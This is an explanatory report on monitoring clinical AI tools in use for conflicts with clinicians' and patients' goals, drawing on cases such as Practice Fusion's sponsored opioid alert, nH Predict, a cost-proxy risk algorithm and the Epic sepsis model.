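# Monitoring clinical AI tools in use for conflicts with the goals of clinicians and patients

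## What counts as a conflict between a clinical AI tool and its users?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians or patients patient-specific information, alerts or recommendations to inform decisions about care. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US medical device regulator, includes examples ranging from drug-interaction warnings and preventive care reminders to predictions of heart disease, summaries of patient records and software that analyses scans. A tool can do exactly what its developers built it to do and still steer care away from what the doctor or patient is trying to achieve. Monitoring a tool in use partly means looking for such cases.

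Four kinds of tool show the range, and the simplest is a fixed rule. Nurses use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) to spot patients who are getting worse. It gives 0 to 3 points for each vital sign according to a printed table. For example, a breathing rate of 25 or more a minute scores 3, and a heart rate between 91 and 110 scores 1. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* (Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff usually escalate care at a total of 5, or at a 3 on any single sign. Anyone can read the table and dispute a line of it. Flemish geriatricians did so because they were concerned that standard scores served frail older patients badly, and they wrote their own table.

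A learned risk score replaces the table with a statistical model that developers fit to past records. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used one, CHARTwatch, on its general medicine ward since 2020. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes how the software takes in each patient's age, sex, laboratory results and vital signs every hour and classifies the patient as at low, medium or high risk of deterioration. An image reader analyses scans and may, for instance, flag a possible brain bleed for the radiologist. Radiology tools make up the largest share of FDA-approved healthcare AI, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). A language-model assistant takes in the patient's record and produces text, such as a summary or an answer to a question about treatment. Reviewers have to judge that text for accuracy, completeness, tone and safety,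 and *AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), acknowledges that good methods for doing so are still being developed.

### Whose objective?

Clinicians, patients, hospitals, vendors and insurers all have a stake in what these tools produce, and their aims can differ even when they agree on the facts. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-year-old boy, short for his age but with no known disorder, who might take growth hormone. His endocrinologist weighs rare side effects and two years of daily injections against little or no gain in height. The boy may think that even two centimetres would be worth it. The insurer and the drug maker may each have a different view. Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* recounts a similar case, in which the language model GPT-4 recommended the hormone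 when a researcher prompted it to take the endocrinologist's perspective, but gave a scientific rationale for refusing it when prompted to take the insurer's.

Decision analysts handle such cases by separating the probability of an outcome from its utility, meaning how much a given person values it. A model can estimate the chance of two extra centimetres, but it cannot derive from the medical facts how much the boy would value them. Even simple formulas can involve value judgements. Doctors estimate kidney function from a blood test with an equation that, until 2021, guidelines told them to adjust for whether the patient was Black. The adjustment made the estimate more accurate, but hospitals began to challenge it, partly because it could delay a patient's eligibility for a transplant, and a national task force recommended an equation without it. As Yu and colleagues point out, choosing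 to optimise for accuracy was itself a value judgement.

Anyone monitoring a tool therefore has to state the user objective first, including who is using the output and what they want to achieve with it. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* makes the same point about evaluation in general, which requires someone to state the values that count as good performance. One tool may need several user objectives. At St. Michael's, a high-risk score sends an alert to the doctors' phones. The charge nurses receive the risk groups by email and use them to match experienced nurses with sicker patients. The palliative care team gets a daily list and asks the doctors whether a consultation would help. A false alarm interrupts the doctor, has little effect on the charge nurse, and may start a conversation about end-of-life care for someone who is going to recover.

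### Conflict and error

A conflict of objectives is a lasting mismatch between what a tool's outputs promote and what the clinician or patient is trying to achieve. An isolated error is not a conflict. If an image-reading tool misses a bleed because the patient moved in the scanner, everyone involved still wanted the bleed found. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the complaint would remain if the tool performed exactly to its specification. If it would, the dispute is about the specification itself rather than an error.

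Real data are seldom so easy to classify. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, assigns senior clinicians and safety teams the task of distinguishing random variation from systematic bias or drift (a change over time in a model's inputs, or in how they relate to outcomes). One doctor's refusal of a recommendation means little, but forty refusals of the same recommendation by different doctors need an explanation, even though the cause may be a software fault.

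Some disagreements have no right answer. Flory, Ancker and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model GPT-4 Compared to Endocrinologist Responses*, asked GPT-4 and endocrinologists which glucose-lowering drug to choose first in cases that were not clear-cut. An evaluator who counted every disagreement with the endocrinologists as a mistake could record a difference in priorities as inaccuracy.

### Four sources of conflict

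Developers can train a model only on recorded data. A recorded quantity that stands in for what users care about is called a proxy target, and it may be the wrong one, as when cost stands in for illness. Records don't list deterioration itself, so developers use events such as transfer to intensive care. Suppose a hospital's intensive care unit seldom admits anyone over 85. A model trained on its transfers will correctly predict who gets transferred, but it will give very old patients low scores however ill they are. The choice of outcome also changes how good a model looks. In test data, 31% of the admissions that CHARTwatch flagged ended in one of the four outcomes used in training: death, intensive care, a step-up unit or palliative care. Only 17% ended in death or intensive care.

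A tool can also predict the right thing but make the wrong trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. For example, a hospital might set a sepsis alert to miss almost no cases. A night nurse caring for a dozen patients alone could then be interrupted by so many false alarms that she stops looking at the alerts.

In other cases the output serves a third party's interest. For example, a prescribing assistant might rank first the drug on which the hospital gets the largest discount, when the patient would do better on the drug ranked third. The doctor sees the ranking but cannot see the reason for it. Cost guidance can be legitimate, and the FDA counts formulary guidelines, which tell prescribers which drugs a hospital or insurer prefers, among ordinary examples of decision support. A conflict arises when the ranking departs from what the doctor and patient want from it.

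A tool can also conflict with its users by fitting poorly with the patient's values or with clinicians' work. Most algorithms recommend whichever treatment maximises life expectancy, according to *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, though a patient may prefer the one that minimises pain. For example, an assistant might propose another round of chemotherapy each time someone opens the record of a woman with advanced cancer who wants to be comfortable at home. Poor fit with the work is harder to notice. A discharge score might appear in a separate window an hour after the ward round has made its decisions. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, an interview study, one participant described doctors who refuse any tool that sends them to another system, and others who would put up with it if it helped. Participants wanted a tool to add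 something to what they already knew, while the AI experts in the study tended to put performance metrics first.

### Measuring accuracy

Three of those metrics matter most here. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the tool flags. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the outcome, so at a PPV of 20%, staff must check five flagged patients, on average, to find one who will have it. Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches observed risk. In a well-calibrated tool, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome.

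PPV depends heavily on how common the outcome is. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the tool leaves alone, and with it the relation is

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, put the prevalence of deterioration on general wards at about 0.02 per patient-day. At that rate, a score with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity has a PPV of about two-thirds. If specificity drops to 96%, the PPV falls to one-third. They object to the measure usually reported, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. The AUC ignores prevalence and pools every possible alert threshold, including some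 that no ward would tolerate. IHI reports a heart-failure readmission model whose AUC passed the standard test, although most of its high-risk flags were wrong.

### One model, two thresholds

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 ward patients, 50 will deteriorate. The hospital has one model and is choosing between two alert thresholds.

| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating patients flagged | 40 | 30 |
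| Deteriorating patients missed | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms | 160 | 45 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| PPV | 20% | 40% |

Moving from B to A finds 10 more patients and adds 115 false alarms, or 11.5 per extra detection. A nurse who would accept at most 8 false alarms to catch one more patient should want B, while a safety lead who would accept up to 20 should want A. The model and its AUC are the same in both cases, and measuring its accuracy further will not resolve their disagreement.

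Calibration helps show where the nurse and the safety lead disagree. Someone who accepts *k* false alarms per detection should want an alert whenever a patient's risk exceeds 1/(*k* + 1), which is about 11% for the nurse and 5% for the safety lead. Of the 125 patients whom A flags and B does not, 10 deteriorate. Their 8% risk is between the two thresholds, so the safety lead should want alerts for these patients and the nurse should not.

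Using a statistical formula to set the "optimal" threshold still means choosing how many false alarms to accept. Youden's index, a common method, maximises sensitivity plus specificity. With 50 deteriorating patients and 950 others, this means accepting 19 false alarms per extra detection, which is close to the safety lead's figure, though nobody on the ward chose it. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, applied several methods to one model in a Korean hospital. Youden's index gave 19.2 alarms per 100 patient-days and a sensitivity of 78%. The F1 score, another standard method, gave 0.7 alarms and 19%. The team preferred a cutoff that gave 6.4 alarms and 59%, within the range of 3 to 10 alarms it considered workable. The study was retrospective and several of its authors work for the model's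 vendor, but the methods gave widely different results whether or not one accepts the team's preferred cutoff.

*From Sentiment to Signal* proposes that developers agree on an alert budget with the clinical team before training a model. In its example, a 20-bed intensive care unit scores each patient six times a day, and its staff will accept at most two alerts a day, with at least one in three worth acting on. The model must then alert on no more than 1.7% of scores, with a PPV of at least 33%. Such an agreement makes the trade-off explicit, but the nurse and the safety lead would still have to negotiate it.

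### What testing before use leaves out

Tests before deployment usually compare a model's predictions with recorded outcomes. If the recorded outcome is a bad proxy, a model that predicts it accurately still scores well. The data also don't show how many interruptions a nurse will tolerate or what a patient would have chosen. Silent mode, in which a hospital runs the tool on live data without showing its output to those giving care, is closer to real conditions. At St. Michael's, it exposed unstable database connections and a change in how the laboratory measured troponin, a marker of heart damage. It could not show how staff would respond to alerts, because they did not receive any.

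In use, CHARTwatch gave more false alerts than clinicians had asked for. They wanted about two per true alert, and the developers chose thresholds that reached a PPV of 40% in validation data. On the broad four-part outcome, PPV was 30.6% in the later test data and 27.2% in use, or 2.7 false alerts per true one. The AUC for that outcome rose from 0.735 in the test data to 0.768 in use, so anyone monitoring only AUC would have seen an improvement. The pandemic had changed the ward in the meantime, which makes the cause of the fall in PPV hard to identify. Users also reported that a few patients were setting off a very large number of alerts, and in March 2022, well over a year into full use, the team began silencing alerts after a patient's fifth.

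Hospitals often have no plan for detecting such conflicts. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools came with a plan for surveillance after deployment. Complaints and serious incidents will reveal some problems, but according to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), such reactive signals are unlikely to be enough on their own. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe a fuller scheme at Stanford Health Care, where staff check that the system is running, remains accurate, and still benefits clinicians and patients. Conflicts of objectives belong mostly under the last check. The Stanford team also names conflicting priorities and definitions of success within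 hospitals as one of the obstacles to monitoring.

The three main ways to look for conflicts are audits, usage logs and qualitative studies. In an audit, the tool's owner or an outsider checks its outputs against a stated standard. This can expose a bad proxy, but only if the standard is something other than the proxy. A usage log is a time-stamped record of when a tool ran, what it received and returned, who saw it and what they did next. It can show where overrides (clinicians' decisions to dismiss or act against a recommendation) cluster. Qualitative studies use interviews and observation. They reach fewer people but can uncover their reasons, which are easy to guess wrongly from a log. At St. Michael's, the weekly share of alerts followed by the extra vital-sign checks in the protocol rose from an average of 65% in the first months to 74% in early 2022. Pou-Prom and colleagues attribute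 the rise to growing familiarity with the system. Somebody would have to ask the nurses whether they thought the extra checks were worth making.

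## Can a tool serve someone other than the clinician and the patient?

It can, and in one US case the company responsible has admitted it. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco firm, gave doctors free electronic health record software and made money from drug companies that paid to have alerts built into it. An opioid manufacturer paid for an alert about pain. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true in a deal to defer prosecution, describes how the two companies designed the alert.

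### The Practice Fusion alert

The companies began talks in autumn 2013. At first they discussed using the software to check whether patients were suitable for long-term opioid treatment, including whether they had a history of substance abuse, but they did not pursue the idea. By March 2015 doctors were prescribing lower doses as the dangers of opioids became better known, and Practice Fusion pitched an alert built around the sales objectives of the manufacturer's three extended-release opioids. The drugs are highly addictive, and the leading one was labeled only for severe, continuous pain that other treatments could not manage. The pitch targeted patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous and less profitable.

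Practice Fusion's staff estimated that the alert would bring the manufacturer 2,777 patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue. The employee running the account told colleagues, "Don't include the ROI in the proposal," and said they would explain the return on investment in person. The contract took effect on 1 March 2016, at $815,100 for the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past data. It stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage use of the manufacturer's own products.

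In January 2016 the manufacturer's director of e-marketing asked for the alert to include a box where doctors could record that they had started an extended-release opioid, hoping it would prompt them to reconsider the treatment later. A few days afterwards, Practice Fusion's director of national accounts, who was not a physician, sent back a draft that listed extended-release opioids as a treatment option. The chief medical officer, who lacked experience in treating pain, approved the change. That March, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued a guideline advising doctors to prefer non-opioid treatment for chronic pain and, if they did use opioids, to start with immediate-release ones. People designing the alert at both companies read the guideline and left its recommendations out.

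The alert went live in July 2016 and had three parts. The first encouraged doctors to record a pain score from 0 to 10. The second suggested a longer questionnaire for patients with chronic pain or repeated scores of 4 or more. The third called for a follow-up plan and offered a menu of nine options, including physical therapy, surgery and opioids, either "short-acting" or "long-acting/extended release". Although a doctor could defend any of these options for some patient, the menu presented extended-release opioids as equal to safer treatments, even for patients with moderate or short-lived pain who had never taken an opioid.

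By the end of November 2016 the alert had fired during 21 million visits, involving 7.5 million patients and 97,000 healthcare providers. In a December presentation, Practice Fusion told the manufacturer that prescribing was shifting from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. The presentation also reported that pain fell in 39% of patients on extended-release opioids, the smallest share among the several treatments it compared. One of the manufacturer's lawyers considered pausing the programme, but the alert ran until spring 2019 and fired about 230 million times.

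Practice Fusion admitted that providers who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. Doctors with many patients in pain would probably see more alerts and prescribe more opioids anyway, so this comparison does not show how much of the difference the alert caused. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020) also includes a stronger statement, that the alert caused tens of thousands of additional prescriptions. Practice Fusion did not admit this, and agreed to do so only if it broke the agreement and failed to remedy the breach.

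Practice Fusion did not report itself. Federal prosecutors in Vermont demanded documents in March 2017, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Allscripts' Practice Fusion hit with grand jury subpoena over meaningful use claims*. The company repeatedly told the government that it had found nothing troubling. In November 2018 prosecutors told the company that they did not consider it cooperative, and then pursued part of the investigation covertly. The company did not cooperate or remove all the alerts that drug companies had paid for until prosecutors said in spring 2019 that they were ready to bring charges.

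In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, made up of a $25.4 million criminal fine, a forfeiture of $959,700 (the contract price) and $118.6 million in civil settlements. The civil settlements also covered claims about thirteen other sponsored alerts and false certification of the software, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. Apart from the conduct admitted in the criminal case, those claims remain allegations. Prosecutors did not name the opioid manufacturer, but RACmonitor's *EHR vendor Settles Landmark Case Alleging Acceptance of Kickbacks from Pharma Company* cites a Reuters report that it was Purdue Pharma. Allscripts, Practice Fusion's parent company, told Medical Xpress (2020) that the conduct predated its purchase of the firm. The contract did predate the purchase, but the alert was still running in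 spring 2019, when Allscripts owned the company.

The pain alert was a fixed rule, so anyone could compare its menu with the CDC guideline and see what was missing. A learned model has no such menu, so reviewers would have to infer a sponsor's influence from many outputs. The sponsor could influence the model through the choice of training data, the outcome it predicts or the threshold for an alert. With a language-model assistant, the sponsor could influence the documents it searches or the instructions its developer gives it. The evidence about money and motive, such as contracts, sales forecasts and emails about edits, would look much the same for any kind of software the sponsor was paying for.

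### nH Predict

nH Predict predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses it for stays in skilled nursing facilities that UnitedHealth covers through Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of US public insurance for older people. In November 2023, patients and the estates of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it and naviHealth used the tool in place of doctors to deny coverage. No court has yet decided what role the tool played in the denials.

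UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) calls that allegation false. The company has also told the court that the claim rests on a "faulty premise", because it does not use nH Predict to make coverage determinations. In February 2025 the court dismissed five of the seven claims, ruling that federal Medicare law overrode them. The remaining two concern UnitedHealth's contract with its members, whose plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would decide insurance claims. The plaintiffs might therefore win even if nH Predict's predictions were accurate.

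An accurate prediction can still lead to a bad decision. Suppose the model correctly predicts that patients like a woman with a broken hip need a median of 17 days in a nursing facility. Half of those patients need longer. If the insurer stops paying for everyone on day 17, many will lose coverage while they still need care. Whether this happens depends largely on how freely reviewers can depart from the prediction, and on what happens to reviewers who do.

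The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) gives the plaintiffs access to some of that evidence. In March the magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on nH Predict's development goals, on the savings it projected from buying naviHealth, on the pay and performance reviews of staff who recommend post-acute care, and on its internal AI review board's oversight of the tool. She did not require it to produce the data, rules, source code or medical guidelines behind the tool. The plaintiffs may learn much about what the companies wanted from the tool but still be unable to test its predictions.

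The order also cites a Senate investigation from October 2024, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth adopted the contractor and the tool together, we can't tell from the increase alone which was responsible. Comparing types of facilities might help, since UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term acute care hospitals. If denials there rose as steeply as in nursing facilities, the tool would be a less likely cause. But the court found UnitedHealth's policies at those facilities irrelevant to the contract claims and did not order the company to produce them.

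The case is still at an early stage. Lawyers had taken no depositions on the facts by August 2026, when the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a defence to a new theory of damages. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

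### Advertising in AI reference tools

AI reference tools answer clinicians' questions from medical literature, and some developers fund them with advertising. OpenEvidence, for example, has offered free access to US clinicians while selling advertising space. Doctors who ask about treatments for a disease are a valuable audience for companies that sell those treatments.

Advertising could conflict with the doctor's aims in two ways. A drug company might influence the answer itself, by affecting which studies the tool retrieves or how it describes them. Or an advertisement beside a sound answer might change what the doctor prescribes. Practice Fusion's staff drew this distinction in an internal email in April 2014. They warned that letting sponsors' money influence clinical decisions had legal implications, and contrasted this with a marketing banner that could "influence prescribing behavior".

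Defenders of advertising usually say that the publisher labels it and keeps it apart from the content, as medical journals have long promised to do. Advertising revenue also lets doctors use a tool that they or their hospitals might otherwise have to buy. Selling advertisements is not evidence that the tool's answers favour the advertisers. However, keeping the sales team away from the answers addresses only the first kind of influence.

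Testing for each kind requires a different comparison. To test the answers, an auditor could ask the same clinical questions before, during and after a drug's advertising campaign, and count how often the drug comes first or appears without its main risks. The auditor would need to repeat each question many times because a language model's wording varies. Paired cases that differ in one detail, a method covered later, could also help. To measure the effect of the advertisements, the company could show them to a random half of doctors and compare what the two halves prescribe. The auditor could run the first test from outside the company, but the second requires the company's cooperation and access to prescribing records.

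### AI note-writing and billing

AI note-writing tools listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. In the United States, what a doctor can charge for an office visit depends on the complexity of the decisions made or on the time spent. Medicare Advantage plans also receive more money for members with more recorded illness. A fuller note can therefore support a bigger bill, even if the patient received the same care.

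Insurers worry that these tools push billing up. Hospitals and vendors reply that doctors used to leave work out of their notes because they were short of time, so the higher bills reflect care they were already giving. Billing would rise after a hospital adopts the tool under either explanation, so the rise doesn't show who is right. Either way, insurers pay more, and sometimes patients do too, since they may owe a share of the larger charge.

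The first step is to separate the charge per visit from the number of visits. A doctor who spends less time typing may see more patients and bring in more revenue without billing any visit at a higher level. If the charge per visit has risen, someone has to compare the bills with what happened during the visits. Independent coders could listen to recordings of visits from before and after adoption, without knowing which were which, and decide what level of billing each one justified.

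Suppose doctors billed 40% of visits at a high level before adopting the tool and 46% afterwards. If the coders find that 46% of visits justified the high level in both periods, the doctors had been underbilling and the tool corrected it. If only 40% justified it in both periods, the care given didn't justify the additional charges. The share that justified it might also have risen from 40% to 46%, because doctors freed from typing were dealing with more problems per visit or because sicker patients were coming in. The coders would have to compare individual bills as well as totals, since overbilling one patient can cancel out underbilling another.

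Hospitals will often lack recordings from before adoption, but they could record visits by doctors who have not yet started using the tool. They can also check notes against other records. If a note contains a new diagnosis of heart failure, the patient's prescriptions, tests or later admissions should usually support it. A diagnosis that appears in the note and on the bill but leads to no treatment or follow-up is worth checking. It may still be correct, since a doctor can reasonably decide to leave a stable condition alone.

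### Checks for a third party's interest

Monitoring can start with the record of who paid for each alert. US certification rules have required health record software to let users see the source, developer and funder of rule-based decision support, along with its release and revision dates. *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), guidance from ONC, the federal office for health information technology, urged clinicians to ask their managers and software developers to show them these details. Docnotes' *When sponsored CDS is a crime* (2020) reported that a Practice Fusion alert for Gaucher disease, a rare inherited disorder, named the drug company Genzyme as its funder, but could not establish whether all the sponsored alerts named theirs.

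Knowing who funded a tool gives a doctor reason to be careful but doesn't show what the funder changed. To see that, a hospital needs a record of who asked for each change, the reason they gave, and who approved it. For the pain alert, this record would have shown that a marketing director requested an opioid checkbox and that a chief medical officer with no experience treating pain approved the opioid option. Practice Fusion's settlement went further and required an independent body to approve any sponsored alert before launch. Prosecutors later alleged that the company had not given the first overseer adequate access and had not replaced it after it resigned. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*, the company denied this and in March 2022 settled for $200,000 and an eleven-week extension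 of the agreement.

Reviewers can also compare a tool's advice with guidelines that the sponsor did not choose. Sponsor involvement is a concern because the Justice Department alleged that Practice Fusion let drug companies select the guidelines behind some alerts. The comparison should cover whether each option is acceptable, what the tool omits, and the order in which it lists options. A departure from the guidelines is a reason to ask questions, but it does not prove commercial influence, because guidelines go out of date and do not cover every patient.

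Finally, analysts can look for a change in prescribing, coding or discharge after a tool goes live, using a comparison group that did not receive it. The simplest estimate is

effect = (change among users of the tool) − (change in the comparison group).

Suppose extended-release opioid prescriptions fall from 20 to 18 per 1,000 visits in clinics with a pain alert, and from 20 to 14 in similar clinics without it. Checking only the clinics with the alert would look reassuring, but the comparison suggests that the alert kept prescriptions 4 per 1,000 visits higher than they would have been. This could have happened in 2016, because the CDC published its opioid guideline four months before Practice Fusion's alert went live. The estimate assumes that prescribing would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the alert. Analysts can partly check this by seeing whether the two groups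 moved together in earlier years.

A single clinic would seldom have enough patients for this analysis, and a hospital that counts extra revenue among a tool's benefits may not be eager to do it. Vendors are often better able to do the analysis. Practice Fusion had prescribing data from practices across the country, and by December 2016 its staff had charted how prescribing shifted towards extended-release opioids after the alert went live. They presented the results to the opioid manufacturer as a measure of the programme's success.

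## How does an audit find that a model predicts the wrong thing?

Drug companies paid Practice Fusion to build their interests into its alerts. A model can also conflict with its users' goals unintentionally, because its developers trained it to predict a poor proxy. Routine accuracy checks will not reveal this, and neither will the statistical tests that Dolin and colleagues propose for detecting a drop in performance after deployment, because neither method checks whether the outcome label is the right target.

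A target audit examines the label that developers trained the model to predict. The auditor states what users want from the score, identifies the training label, and chooses measures of the users' aim that don't depend on that label. The auditor then compares patients with equal scores to look for groups whose need is greater than their scores indicate, and selects patients again using a better target.

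### An algorithm that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known audit of this kind. It examined a commercial algorithm that helped decide which patients would get extra support, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm was typical of those that US health systems applied to millions of patients. The health systems wanted to help patients with complex health needs, but the developer had trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

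Cost was a plausible proxy for medical need because sick people generally cost more to treat, and insurers record every payment, while no database records need directly. The algorithm did not use race as an input, so checking its inputs would not have revealed a problem.

The researchers had scores, insurance claims and health records for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers measured illness by counting each patient's active chronic conditions and by looking at test results, such as blood pressure and blood sugar, that show whether a disease is under control. The test results were a useful check because a count of diagnoses, like cost, can miss illness in people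 who seldom see a doctor, such as undiagnosed diabetes. If Black patients' illnesses went undiagnosed more often, the count would understate how ill they were.

The central comparison is simple. At each score *s*, the auditor calculates

gap in need at *s* = (average need in group A at *s*) − (average need in group B at *s*),

and then does the same for the training target. Black and White patients with equal scores went on to have roughly equal costs, so the algorithm was doing what its developer had built it to do. But the Black patients were considerably sicker. At the 97th percentile they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. A gap in need without a gap in the training target points to the wrong target. If both gaps had been large, the algorithm would also have been predicting cost badly for one of the groups.

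Unequal access to care explains the difference. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose each condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for people with easy access to doctors and $1,600 for people without it. A programme admits everyone with predicted costs of at least $8,000. People with easy access qualify with four conditions, while the others need five, even if the model predicts every patient's costs perfectly.

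To estimate the effect on who got help, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They swapped the healthiest White patients above the 97th percentile for sicker Black patients below it, and stopped when the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained their own models on the same data. Among the highest-scoring patients, 14.1% were Black when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. This near doubling is a better guide than the simulation to what a hospital could achieve by changing the target, because the simulation used each patient's actual illness, which no model would know in advance.

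The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own commercially insured patients and found the same pattern. It then worked with the researchers to test a target that combined cost with health. The new target reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores by 84%. The test used past data, so it shows that a better target was feasible but not that any patient received better care.

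The result of an audit depends on how the auditor defines the users' aim. The algorithm was fine for an insurer setting next year's budget, because the insurer wants to know about cost. A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy for need, since someone with five well-controlled conditions may gain less from a dedicated nurse than someone with two uncontrolled ones. An auditor should try several measures of need and be more confident in the finding if they all show a gap in the same direction.

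### The Epic Sepsis Model

Cost was the wrong thing to predict for finding sick patients. A model's target can also be the right disease but with the wrong timing. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies record software to more than half of US hospitals, offers a model that scores each inpatient's sepsis risk several times an hour. Doctors and nurses want it to warn them about sepsis they have not yet recognised.

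Epic developed the first version of its sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who later tested the model, explained that Epic counted a case as sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Hospitals bill differently, so the codes were unreliable. The timing was arguably a worse problem, because a model trained on this target learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, while users want it to find the cases that clinicians recognise late or miss.

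In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital. They replaced Epic's definition of sepsis with one that combined the CDC's surveillance criteria with diagnosis codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%), with a PPV of 12%.

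A model can predict the right target badly, so these results alone do not show that Epic chose the wrong one. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Retraining on data from such centres might improve its predictions there, but if the target is wrong, retraining will only make the model better at predicting the wrong thing.

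An auditor can separate the two problems by checking the same scores against both the developer's label and the users' aim. If the scores do badly on both, the model is inaccurate. If they do well on the label but badly on the aim, the problem is the label, as it was with the cost algorithm. Nobody ran exactly this comparison at Michigan. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) cite a study by Cull and colleagues that defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83. That is close to Epic's own figure, but the study took place at a different hospital, so the definition may not account for the whole difference from the Michigan result.

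### Predictions made before treatment

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the timing more directly in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They took the model's scores from 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations and looked up when clinicians first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Any of these orders suggests that the clinicians already suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, one of them came before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers then measured the model's accuracy three times, using an earlier cutoff for the scores each time.

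| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Random scores would achieve an AUC of 0.5, and about 5% of the patients had sepsis, so before clinicians acted, alerts gave them almost no information. Counting only scores from before the first blood culture, a test doctors often order when they strongly suspect sepsis, lowered the AUC most. The model's inputs included antibiotics, and in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), researcher Jenna Wiens said the team suspected that some of the model's data encoded clinicians' own suspicion, perhaps unintentionally.

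The decline may also have occurred because the record contains less information early in a stay, which should make any model do worse. To test this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders from the current stay. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 for those made before treatment. The AUC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Scarce data could therefore explain a good part of the decline, and the model's reliance on clinicians' orders probably explains some of the rest. Whatever the cause, the tool was failing at the job its users wanted it to do.

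Another study, which EHRIntelligence reported, reached a similar conclusion by comparing when clinicians first acted against a suspected infection with when the score reached the alert threshold. At the higher thresholds, clinicians had typically acted 68 to 145 minutes earlier.

### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company's argument that the researchers used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Epic said the researchers chose a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, but that doctors and ward nurses would want a higher one. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

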